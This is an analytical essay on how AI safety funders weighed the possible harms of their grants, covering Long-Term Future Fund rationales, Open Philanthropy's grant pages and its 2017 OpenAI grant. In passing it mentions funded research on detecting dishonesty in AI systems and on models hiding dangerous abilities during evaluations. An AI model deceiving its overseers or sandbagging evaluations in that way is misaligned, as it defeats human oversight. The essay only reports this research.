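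Oliver Habryka had discussed closely related research a year earlier, in his entry on Turner, without mentioning capabilities. The fund had given a team led by Turner $115,411 for its work on steering language models, and Habryka wrote that he wanted the field to try such obvious ideas exhaustively. The later entry, in the next report, did discuss harm from capabilities, but it had a different author, and the managers had faced public questions about capabilities in the meantime.

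In 2019 Habryka had feared that Turner's research would bring dubious assumptions into the field. By 2023 he still disagreed with Turner's choice of directions, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner had found more than Habryka expected. He also said the work had already done harm, because Turner had presented his theorems about when AI systems seek power in a very formal, academic way, and people had kept reading too much into them. Habryka regretted this and had often seen it happen with work meant to make the field look legitimate. The grant to Thiergart and MacDiarmid also paid for academic presentation, but Zhang did not discuss whether it might mislead readers in the same way.

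Caleb Parikh's entry on Conjecture comes closer than any other in either report to quantifying a harm. Conjecture, an AI safety organisation, wanted to bring about 40 people to a two-day workshop in Japan, half AI researchers and half alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. Parikh liked the idea, partly because he knew of very little safety outreach to strong research communities in Asia. But he doubted the integrity and judgement of Conjecture's chief executive, and was unsure whether the workshop would increase the organisation's influence in ways that would concern him. He also suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would free its money for activities he liked less. He estimated that these concerns together made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he did not claim the figure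 was reliable.

The estimate does not count as "quantified", because it combines a possible harm with the possibility that the grant might change nothing. Parikh's multiplier is also a poor way to represent harm, because it can lower the grant's estimated value but never make it negative. If the workshop's benefits are worth 8 units, multiplying by a quarter leaves 2, the same as subtracting a harm of 6. But if the harm is 10, the grant is worth −2, and no positive multiplier can turn 8 into −2.

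Ladish was starting an organisation, Palisade Research, to assess the risks of AI and explain them to the public, AI companies and governments. Parikh was generally sceptical of people who took up policy-related work without first working in a similar area where mistakes matter less. He was reassured because Ladish was making plans with experienced policy professionals and had a reasonable attitude to the downsides, which Parikh did not specify. He was most excited about the plan to demonstrate what AI can do in cyberattacks, and he did not discuss whether attackers might learn from the demonstrations.

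Fund managers disagreed about Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The main evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it closely were not convinced it was good enough. Some managers doubted the quality of the work and worried that newcomers who saw it first would think less of the whole field. The grant passed in a vote. Zhang said the fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the others more neutral, since one person's strong support might be a better sign of an unusually valuable project than mild agreement. He did not say how the fund treated a grant when one manager strongly feared it would do harm.

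Mukobi's entry concerns harm to the grantee himself. He was doing a master's degree at Stanford, and the managers thought this carried lower downside risks and fewer personal burdens than independent research, because universities offer more social support and mental health safeguards. The copy of the report on the fund's website omits this entry.

The rationales for two grants outside AI also discussed possible harms. Habryka feared that a funder focused on the long-term future could damage local meetups for readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* by giving organisers a reason to recruit members for causes they had not come for. He left the question unresolved because the grant was only $22,000. Zhang wrote that an anonymous grantee's research on the security of new biotechnology had nontrivial downside risks even if done well. He did not specify the risks, and said he had relied on advisers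 more than he liked in judging that the work should go ahead.

Some later rationales left out harms that earlier writers had raised. In 2019 Habryka had considered whether Robert Miles's videos might turn AI safety into a tribal issue. By 2024 a typical video had 100,000 to 200,000 views, several times as many as before, and the fund gave Miles another $121,575. Zhang had doubts about how few videos Miles was making and whether his other projects were worth as much, but did not mention politics.

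False reassurance is also missing from the rationales, though Thomas Larsen came close to discussing it. He recommended $167,480 for four researchers developing a way to detect dishonesty inside AI systems. He expected the detector to fail if developers trained a system against it, so they would have to choose between continuing with a dangerous system and breaking the detector. He still thought progress on detection was good because a warning could help stop development in time. He did not consider that developers might keep relying on a detector that no longer worked.

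### Sample grants for donors

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund tried another way of showing donors how it made decisions. It published descriptions of fictional but representative grants that it might make over the next six months, depending on how much money it raised. In November it published lightly disguised versions of promising applications it had recently turned down. One applicant had asked for about $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess. The fund described the tasks, the aim of the research and the applicant's experience as a machine learning engineer.

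These samples are a poor guide to harm because they illustrate what the fund could support with more money. The managers would not fund a project they thought would make the world worse, however much money they had, so it would not belong on the list. A sample could mention a small harm, as some of the real entries do. But since the grants are invented or disguised, it could not show whether the fund changed the amount or terms of a particular grant in response.

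A reader of the November post suggested that such posts would discourage fewer applicants if they also listed grants just above the funding bar. In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* included both narrowly rejected and narrowly accepted projects, again in fictionalised form.

### Whether the fund advances AI capabilities

The managers wrote most openly about harm in 2023, in reply to a would-be donor. The donor said they would have sent the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing AI capabilities. This seemed at least partly true to the donor, who also objected to links with organisations such as Anthropic.

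Zhang replied, speaking only for himself, that he could not promise a donation would do more good than harm. He thought hardly anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be very confident of doing so, and gave 60 or 70 percent as a rough upper limit. He said he and his colleagues were conscious of the risk of advancing AI capabilities but probably disagreed about how much weight to give it and which projects carried most of it. He guessed the fund handled this risk better than most or all other large funders with similar aims. He thought a careful donor who cared only about avoiding this risk could still do better, because the fund was also trying to do as much good as possible.

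He also offered reasons to be suspicious of the fund. Its managers were more optimistic than many of the forum's readers about prosaic alignment, which tries to make AI systems roughly like current ones safe without a new theory of intelligence. Zhang expected this research to advance AI capabilities, as a side effect, more than other kinds would. Some grantees also went on to work at Anthropic or DeepMind, another leading AI company. Zhang thought safety work at such companies was probably good but admitted that reasonable people disagreed. In the 2024 report he cited as a sign of success that Anthropic had apparently hired some independent researchers the fund had supported, which the would-be donor might have counted as a harm.

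Zhang went further and blamed the wider community around the fund for some of the worst capabilities externalities of the previous decade. Most of his examples came from outside technical safety research, such as DeepMind. Its founders were concerned about safety when they started the company, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had introduced them to their first funder. Within technical safety research, Zhang thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was the strongest candidate for such an externality.

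Lawrence Chan, another manager, had recently evaluated more of the fund's AI safety applications than anyone else. He sympathised with the concern, but argued that people who had advanced AI in the name of safety had nearly always set out to improve capabilities. He saw only one exception, a few people who had begun applying human feedback to language models. He thought research aimed at a goal advanced that goal far more than accidental contributions did, and inferred that safety research did much less for capabilities than for safety.

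Chan also suspected that refusing grants could do harm. He knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted secure work close to safety and could find nothing better. He thought a grant would make many of the applicants he wanted to fund less likely to join such a company. Zhang agreed that this was true while the fund was short of money. With more money, the fund would also support less experienced people who were still learning, and Zhang expected those grants to carry a greater risk of advancing capabilities.

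Chan's first argument is stronger against the concern that safety papers leak useful techniques than against the concern that a grant starts someone on a career in AI development. His second argument addresses careers, but it depends on his impressions from conversations and on what applicants would have done without a grant. The fund could have tested it by following up with rejected applicants.

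Habryka found the donor's worry plausible and could offer little reassurance. He tried to counteract the risk in his own evaluations, but by then he handled only a small minority of the fund's grants. He thought it unlikely that AI safety was simply a front, and more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had largely captured the field and were using it to build their own influence. If so, a grant could do harm by strengthening those people, even if the research it paid for had no commercial use.

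Another participant listed ways a promising alignment grant might backfire. For example, a partial fix could give false reassurance by encouraging companies to push capabilities further than they otherwise would, or by preventing a small disaster that would have frightened governments into acting. The participant still favoured funding alignment research, because they thought capabilities would almost certainly outpace alignment without it. In one comment, they listed more ways for a grant to do harm than appeared in all the AI rationales in the two reports combined.

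Zhang and colleagues linked to the exchange in their 2024 report and summarized it by saying the managers were "unable to provide strong assurances". Zhang added that those who replied, himself included, were probably more negative or uncertain than the typical manager.

### Looking back at harmful grants

In the same exchange, Zhang admitted that the fund had not kept good track of grants that did harm. He could not name its ten worst grants or estimate how bad they had been, though he said the managers were working on it.

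A reader of the 2023 payout report asked a related question about grants that paid people to learn new skills. A fund manager said that informal internal checks had found such grants often useful. The fund was trying to involve outside groups in a fuller evaluation, which it expected to publish eventually. The manager thought there was little evidence on longer-term effects because the fund had been making these grants for only a year or two. The reader pointed out that Orpheus Lummis had received one in early 2019. The manager corrected the mistake and promised to pass on some early cases for evaluation.

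Neither the March 2024 report nor the announcement of the fund's closure lists harmful grants or mentions a finished evaluation. The 2024 report describes outcomes for some of the highlighted grants. Mukobi had published papers and received four PhD offers, and Clymer had released his benchmark. Thiergart and MacDiarmid's research had led to two preprints. Zhang did not return to the question of whether companies had used the technique to improve their products, which would have been the outcome to check for a capabilities externality.

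The March 2024 report appears to be the fund's last payout report. If so, the fund has published no reasons for individual grants made in its last two years or more, except for the disguised cases in its late 2024 list.

### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

The managers gave several reasons for closing the fund in 2026: many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017, the managers thought they could do more good elsewhere, and the fund's host had legal and reputational problems. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* does not cite harmful grants as a reason.

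About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects concerned with the long-term future, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started. The old managers will still make the final decisions on this share. About $0.9 million will go to the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The new fund supports early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI, accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals. The announcement's author plans to advise the new fund.

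A commenter on the announcement worried about conflicts of interest, because the field is small and many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

The managers chose a new name because they thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and they wanted Lundin to build his own record and be judged on it. Outsiders could judge that record more easily if they knew his reasons for making grants, but the announcement does not say whether he will publish them. It also does not say whether the old managers will explain how they spend the last $2.8 million.

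## Open Philanthropy's grant pages, long and short

Open Philanthropy made much larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund, and some of its early grant pages ran to several thousand words. Seven pages from 2015 to 2018 cover grants to five organisations working on AI risk. A harm described here as missing from the early pages is missing from all seven. A separate section covers Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

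### The parts of a long page

All seven pages carry a notice that the grantee's staff reviewed the text before publication. On a full-length page, Open Philanthropy then summarised the grant, gave background on the organisation and went through its budget. It also estimated the "room for more funding", meaning how much more money the organisation could use and whether other donors would supply it. The case for the grant usually came next, sometimes followed by a section on risks or reservations. Most pages ended with plans for follow-up.

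Some pages also discussed personal ties. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a competition for research proposals on making AI safe and beneficial, with about $6 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund more of the nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the grant decision. The head of MIRI, which had submitted two proposals, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell. Readers can see from these ties which reservations might have been awkward to write, though the ties do not show that anybody went easy on an applicant.

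The follow-up questions were mostly about output. Open Philanthropy (2017) planned to ask the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, whom it had hired with its $1,995,425 grant and what those hires had produced. It also planned to ask Ought, a new organisation studying how machine learning could help people deliberate, about its progress in hiring, research and testing. Neither list includes a question about damage the grant might have done.

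The largest of the seven grants, $5,555,550 over five years, helped launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* has no section on risks, but it includes a staff forecast. Staff gave a 50 percent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical adviser would consider its reputation reasonably good. The other 50 percent covers every way of falling short, from slow hiring to scandal, so the forecast gives no separate probability of harm.

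### Harm among the reservations

Four of the seven pages have a section on risks, reservations or concerns, but only two of those sections mention a harm.

| Grant | Section on risks | Harm discussed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, research competition, 2015, $1,186,000 | Yes | Counterproductive regulation | Argued |
| Future of Life Institute, general support, 2016, $100,000 | Yes | None | Absent |
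| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016, $5,555,550 | No | None | Absent |
| MIRI, 2016, $500,000 | Yes | Researchers put off safety work; researchers drawn from better places | Argued |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2017, $1,995,425 | Yes | None | Absent |
| MIRI, 2017, $3,750,000 | No | Too strong an endorsement of MIRI's approach | Possibly acted on, in 2016 |
| Ought, 2018, $525,000 | No | None | Absent |

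Open Philanthropy thought the biggest risk of the research competition was that the research would turn out to be useless. It also thought other funders would probably have paid for some of the projects. Both concerns are about failure or wasted money. The harm it discussed was that AI safety work would draw attention to the field and lead governments to adopt counterproductive regulation. On balance, it expected this grant and similar work to make such regulation less likely. It left the reasons to a separate page on AI risk, so the grant page has little more than the conclusion.

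Open Philanthropy returned to this grant two years later, giving readers a rare chance to see whether a funder checked a harm it had predicted. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff counted workshops and papers, and judged that six of the eight projects most likely to have depended on their money had gone fairly well. They did not discuss regulation. They briefly mentioned that Dario Amodei, an adviser on the competition's review panel, might have prevented another harm by stopping money from going to projects that would have damaged the field, but they thought this unlikely and did not describe the damage. They mostly avoided naming projects, for fear of hurting reputations unfairly, so readers could not have traced a harmful project even if staff had found one. One of the two people whose impressions the update reports was Dewey,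 who had helped run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 page on MIRI is the most candid of the seven. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, and settled on $500,000. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research programme. Dewey and the advisers then met for a day. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave its doubts about the research as the main reason for refusing the larger sum.

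One of the four reservations on the page concerns harm. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on safety in case people associated them with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff, and thought more such damage was possible. MIRI's staff saw this passage before publication, so a grantee's review does not necessarily remove sharp criticism.

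Open Philanthropy gave much less evidence for the harm than it gave about the research. It published outside reviews of three papers, but it did not describe any researcher whom MIRI had put off, or any attempt to find out how many there were. It also attached no condition to the money. It expected to ask MIRI's staff for more of their time, partly to discuss its concerns about their activities, but that response is too mild to count as "acted on".

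In its case for the grant, rather than its reservations, Open Philanthropy considered a second harm, that supporting MIRI might draw safety researchers away from places where they could do more good, such as leading AI laboratories. It thought this generally would not happen. It preferred laboratories because its advisers guessed that safety research works best close to the most advanced AI research, and it counted MIRI's distance from such research as a disadvantage. A reader worried that safety research could also advance AI capabilities might have counted that distance as an advantage. None of the seven pages mentions faster AI progress as a harm.

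A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. It was still sceptical of the research, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one of MIRI's results. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* briefly summarises Open Philanthropy's 2016 reservations but omits the one about communication. A reader cannot tell whether MIRI had become more diplomatic or the concern was merely left out.

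That summary does add that the 2016 grant was small partly because a large one might have signalled a stronger endorsement than Open Philanthropy wanted to give. By 2017 it had made more grants in the field, so each one was a weaker signal of its preferences. This counts as a concern about harm if other donors and researchers would have followed the signal towards weaker research. But Open Philanthropy may have been thinking of its own credibility, so the grade in the table is tentative.

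The other two sections on risks are about effectiveness. Open Philanthropy worried that junior researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had too little guidance, and that additional money would achieve less because so much depended on the director, Nick Bostrom. The grant also paid for hiring a specialist in biosecurity and pandemics, but Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether such work could spread dangerous information. In 2016 it gave the Future of Life Institute another $100,000, partly for a news operation and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy doubted that the news operation would improve press coverage or that the campaign would change policy. The concern about regulation does not recur, although the grant could also have increased public attention to AI risk.

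### An amount, a purpose and a focus area

Two later pages cover grants of nearly the same size as the two to the Future of Life Institute. The Safe AI Forum received $1,167,513 in two grants for work on AI policy, about $18,000 less than the research competition received. Open Philanthropy's explanation was two sentences long. The first gave the amount, recipient and purpose, and the second placed the grants in its focus area of risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also wrote two sentences about a $100,000 grant to Samet Oymak, a professor at the University of Michigan, for research on AI control and scalable oversight, which are ways of keeping AI systems in check when people cannot fully trust or follow them. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had published its concern that research grants might provoke bad regulation. A grant for policy work is at least as likely to raise that concern, but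 the Safe AI Forum page does not discuss it.

Writeups for renewals became shorter too. In 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI received $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice its first grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote only that the money would let the centre expand its research and student training. For Ought's $1,593,333 in 2020, Open Philanthropy referred readers to the "pros and cons" in its earlier writeups and said that a committee's combined judgements had set the amount. The 2018 writeup contains a case for the grant but no section of cons.

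The two formats overlapped for a while. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) describes a $32,000 grant in the short form. It appeared a month before the long page on the Future of Humanity Institute, and the page on Ought followed in 2018. Grant size may explain why the AI Impacts page is short, but it cannot explain the short page for the centre at Berkeley.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons for writing less

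Open Philanthropy says it generally published an in-depth writeup of most grants until September 2016. In the post announcing the change, Karnofsky distinguished sharing a lot of information, which he still wanted to do, from sharing enough for outsiders to understand and criticise every decision. GiveWell needed to share that much because it asked the public to follow its recommendations. Open Philanthropy's mission was to give money away effectively, and Karnofsky thought readers could learn how it reasoned from blog posts, annual reviews and pages about each focus area. It would still write in detail about especially representative or interesting grants. He also began to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested completeness.

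He had been disappointed that the long pages drew so little useful feedback. Open Philanthropy could not make its full case to a general audience, so it got few helpful criticisms from that audience and relied instead on people who already knew the field. Because staff now wrote separate internal documents, colleagues may have read reservations that the public never saw.

*Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, whose writer went through the same change of mind, presents the argument against this change. On this view, foundations keep quiet mainly to avoid embarrassment and bad press, or out of habits borrowed from companies and government agencies that have more to lose. The argument is that foundations are free to speak openly and set an example because they do not answer to the public, and that it is a shame they don't. The writer replied that, after some experience, the benefits of openness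 seemed smaller and the drawbacks larger than before, and that the smaller benefits had been the bigger surprise.

That is a fair answer if publishing is meant to improve the funder's decisions. It is weaker for donors and researchers who want to know whether anybody considered the harm a particular grant could do. Karnofsky's substitutes cover the general picture, and an annual review of the whole programme would probably not include a detail as specific as MIRI's effect on other researchers.

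For some grants, not even the amount is public. Karnofsky expected to delay publishing basic details only in rare cases, such as when publication might expose staff to harassment. In 2026, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which estimates how much the field's funders give, had no total for non-public grants.

### Harm in statements about the whole programme

Open Philanthropy continued to publish long texts on AI safety, but they covered its programme as a whole. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 research areas, and staff expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The first three parts describe the areas, the reasons for funding them and the application process. A fourth part, on a separate page, explains what staff wanted from proposals in each area.

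The first three parts don't warn that the research might also make AI systems more powerful, though several of the areas raise the question. One area is using knowledge of a model's inner workings to steer it, which is close to the research that Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund feared would make AI more commercially attractive. Another is training small models that reason much better when they write out long chains of thought. Staff wanted this because written reasoning might be easier to oversee, but a developer could want it for the better reasoning alone. The call also asks for new ways to make AI agents do what their developers tried to prevent, and the first three parts don't discuss who else might use these methods.

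Staff came closer to discussing false reassurance. They suspected that most techniques for making early advanced systems safe would fail once the systems could outsmart people, and they wanted tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities during an evaluation. They raised these doubts about the techniques but did not ask whether funding one that works for a few years could encourage developers to rely on it for too long.

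Berger and Oehlsen take a different view of capabilities externalities in their essay. They summarise an earlier part of their series as arguing that better safety can itself speed up progress, because it makes new technologies more useful and the public more willing to accept them. Zhang described much the same mechanism, but as a danger. Berger and Oehlsen were writing about technology in general and also want to reduce the worst risks from AI, so they could still agree with him about any particular grant. But a funder who counts more useful technology as a benefit has less reason to list it among a grant's risks.

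Besides the doubt about regulation, they quote another from Muehlhauser's 2020 post. He asked whether speeding up AI in general would be good or bad. Faster economic growth might make politics more cooperative, but there would be less time to develop safeguards. If Open Philanthropy did not know whether faster progress was a harm, a program officer could not simply subtract it from the value of a grant.

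Open Philanthropy responded to such doubts by supporting academic research, new institutions and training, and by funding people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies. This keeps the programme from depending on a single view that may be mistaken, but it also means that some of the money has probably gone to people working in the wrong direction, whichever view is right. Berger and Oehlsen do not say which grants they would worry about most, which is unsurprising in an essay about strategy. They come closest to naming a harm when they remark that proposed rules aimed at smaller risks are often too restrictive. The 2015 worry about regulation was similar, but it concerned a particular grant.

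### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. The grant is 320 times the size of MIRI's 2016 grant. In a 2026 post about expanding its work, Coefficient Giving cited it as an example of making a large grant from the start when it has high conviction. It also said that it had shortened its grant investigations and had made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks that year.

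Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Habryka had worried in 2019 that a large sum could make MIRI hire too fast or lose focus, and holding back a third of the money could limit that danger. It could equally be ordinary budgeting, since a funder has no reason to pay for staff and computers before they are needed. The condition is therefore not evidence that Coefficient Giving acted on a fear of harm. Resolution also plans to look for evidence that alignment is hard, which would make the grant less likely to give false reassurance, but it presented this as a research aim rather than a precaution.

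Manifund mentioned the grant in a fundraising post as a sign of its own success. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund treated that money as an investor's stake and calculated that it would now be worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting altogether. Manifund does not mention in the post any harm that the grant to Resolution might do. The calculation could not reveal any either, because it values early grants by how much money their recipients later attract, and a harmful organisation can attract a lot of money.

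## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, an AI developer founded in 2015 and then a nonprofit. The grant was 60 times the size of its grant to MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing up every grant in detail six months earlier, but it gave this one a full public page because of its size and unusual structure (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant investigator reviewed the page but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

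### A partnership with a leading developer

The money was to come in three yearly payments of $10 million. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but it did not argue for that and said the case depended on the chance to influence OpenAI. Good Ventures' *OpenAI* (2017) gives the purpose as general support, so OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work, most of which was then research to advance the state of the art in AI.

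Open Philanthropy wanted close involvement with an industry organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted these criteria best. A third company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge it confidently. Open Philanthropy believed such organisations would be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making safety research more respectable, and shaping policy discussions if transformative AI seemed near. It also hoped to learn about AI research and get to know leading researchers.

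Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy did not explain what he could do if the rest of the board disagreed with him, and it did not make the later payments depend on OpenAI's conduct.

Open Philanthropy said that fully explaining its thinking about the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult, but it gave some reasons. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It found events more than ten years away hard to predict, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to whatever happened. OpenAI also had other funding, so Open Philanthropy would not be providing too large a share of OpenAI's budget. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would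 probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

That last reason also makes it more dangerous to help a leading developer go faster, because if transformative AI is only 20 years away, there is less time to prepare for it. The reasons explain Open Philanthropy's interest in the partnership better than they explain the size of the grant. OpenAI originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a board seat. Open Philanthropy's grant page does not compare the two options. A grant restricted to safety research would have been less likely to speed up AI, although it could still have freed OpenAI's other money for work that would.

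### Follow-up questions and personal ties

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI or in its own thinking, and how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about risk. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few groups most likely to make progress towards transformative AI, a measure by which rapid progress at OpenAI would count in the grant's favour.

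The test for renewal was whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. This allowed for OpenAI not yet being a positive force, but didn't distinguish between having little effect on risk and increasing it. OpenAI could also have passed while increasing risk overall, as long as Karnofsky's presence was making it better. An Effective Altruism Forum user later looked for a published review, found none, and inferred from the lack of further grants that OpenAI had failed the test. Another user pointed out that OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019 and had better sources of money by then, so the lack of a renewal is weak evidence either way.

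In its relationship disclosures, Open Philanthropy wrote that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy did not explain there how it handled the conflict of interest. Technical advisers had helped it identify OpenAI as one of the two best candidates, but a reader cannot tell whether Amodei and Christiano were among them. At the Long-Term Future Fund, by comparison, managers with a conflict of interest abstained from the vote.

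### Harm in the text of the page

The main text of the grant page has no section on risks. Open Philanthropy did not discuss there whether its money or support might speed up AI development, or whether a stronger OpenAI might push other developers to hurry. The main text was the same in April 2024 and November 2025, so Open Philanthropy had not added these concerns after years of public argument. These statements do not cover the page's three footnotes, which are attached to passages about OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, its later statements on that subject, and the share of a grantee's budget that Open Philanthropy likes to provide.

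The first of these passages comes closest to discussing a harm. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely as a way to reduce risk, and Open Philanthropy disagreed. Open Philanthropy thought that wide distribution might help, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might also be important to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It expected the two organisations' different starting assumptions to lead to productive discussion.

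This passage reaches "argued" on the five-level scale because it gives a reason to think that wide distribution could be dangerous. But it concerns a strategy that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from, and Open Philanthropy did not ask whether its own grant could help OpenAI spread dangerous technology.

### What Open Philanthropy had written in 2016

Open Philanthropy could reply that it had already discussed the risks elsewhere. The grant page refers readers to Open Philanthropy's blog for the general case for work on AI risk, and repeats a phrase from Karnofsky's May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In that post, Karnofsky wrote that rapid and unexpected progress could increase the risks from AI by making it harder for society to prepare, and that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might not take enough precautions.

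He also wrote that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good, but speeding up AI was not one of his examples. He feared that raising the profile of AI risk would lead to inaccurate media coverage and then to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation would become hostile to the subject. He thought that if funders encouraged research without support from leading AI researchers, people might take all work on risk less seriously. The post ends with a list of risks and reservations, which includes the danger that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" with its closest advisers but not the danger of faster AI progress.

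Karnofsky opposed regulation at that time partly because it could slow the development of AI systems that posed few risks and did considerable good. He expected AI progress to be positive on the whole, and Open Philanthropy repeated this on the grant page. A charitable explanation for the page's silence is therefore that Open Philanthropy did not regard slightly faster progress as a harm in 2017. But Karnofsky also warned in the post about sudden progress and racing, and neither the post nor the grant page explains why a grant to one of the two leading developers would not contribute to them.

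The post wasn't written to justify a grant like this one either. Karnofsky listed the kinds of grant he expected to make, including support for organisations focused on reducing risk, technical research, policy analysis and training. A partnership with a developer would have fit only under "other giving opportunities". When discussing how neglected the cause was, he mentioned OpenAI as a place where Elon Musk was putting time and money into reducing risk.

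Karnofsky's (2016) companion post from the same month, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains why he gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and explicitly leaves out the risks. Open Philanthropy's older writeup, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discusses only one harm that work in the field might do, which is again premature regulation. Open Philanthropy guessed that its funding would make such regulation less likely, because more careful study should lead to better rules and governments might regulate AI whether or not philanthropists paid attention. It also expected governments to see less need to step in if computer scientists were visibly working on the risks.

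| Harm | Grant page, main text | Posts of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | Absent | Argued as a general danger, but not as an effect of grants |
| Competition between developers | Absent | Argued as a general danger, but not as an effect of grants |
| Powerful AI distributed too widely | Argued, about OpenAI's early strategy | Misuse argued as a general danger, wide distribution not discussed |
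| Counterproductive regulation | Absent | Argued as an effect of grants |

The linked blog contained good reasons to worry about the grant but no response to them.

### Hoffman's objection and the replies

Hoffman had published the objection by early April 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research would contribute to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

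If OpenAI's research contributed to progress toward advanced AI, the presence of a second strong developer made an arms race more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead of everyone else to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. With a credible competitor close behind, it had a reason to hurry. Each side might cut corners because it trusted itself more than the other. OpenAI would also help other competitors by publishing its results, and some of them might care less about safety.

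Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not contribute. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talented people away from organisations working directly on alignment, and newcomers would mistake its research for the main effort to make AI safe. Karnofsky would also spend time on OpenAI that he could have spent on other safety work. Hoffman said he was uncertain and might change his mind.

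Hoffman developed another part of the criticism in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if even $30 million did not matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else in return for the board seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly to avoid signalling such an endorsement, but it mentioned no similar concern on the OpenAI grant page.

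Open Philanthropy's own statements make Hoffman's objection harder to answer. It wrote that it was giving unrestricted money to an organisation that mostly worked on making AI more capable, and that it expected the grant to matter most if transformative AI came soon. Even if a board member made one developer more careful, an arms race would affect all of them.

In the comments, one reader told Hoffman that the picture of a two-party race was factually wrong, since Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had large AI research groups that were older than OpenAI. Another agreed that an arms race was beginning but thought DeepMind had done far more to start it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and the reader expected Asian governments and scientists to respond. Others said that OpenAI was already less open than its name suggested, and that researchers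 would take safety more seriously when it came from a group that also did excellent AI research.

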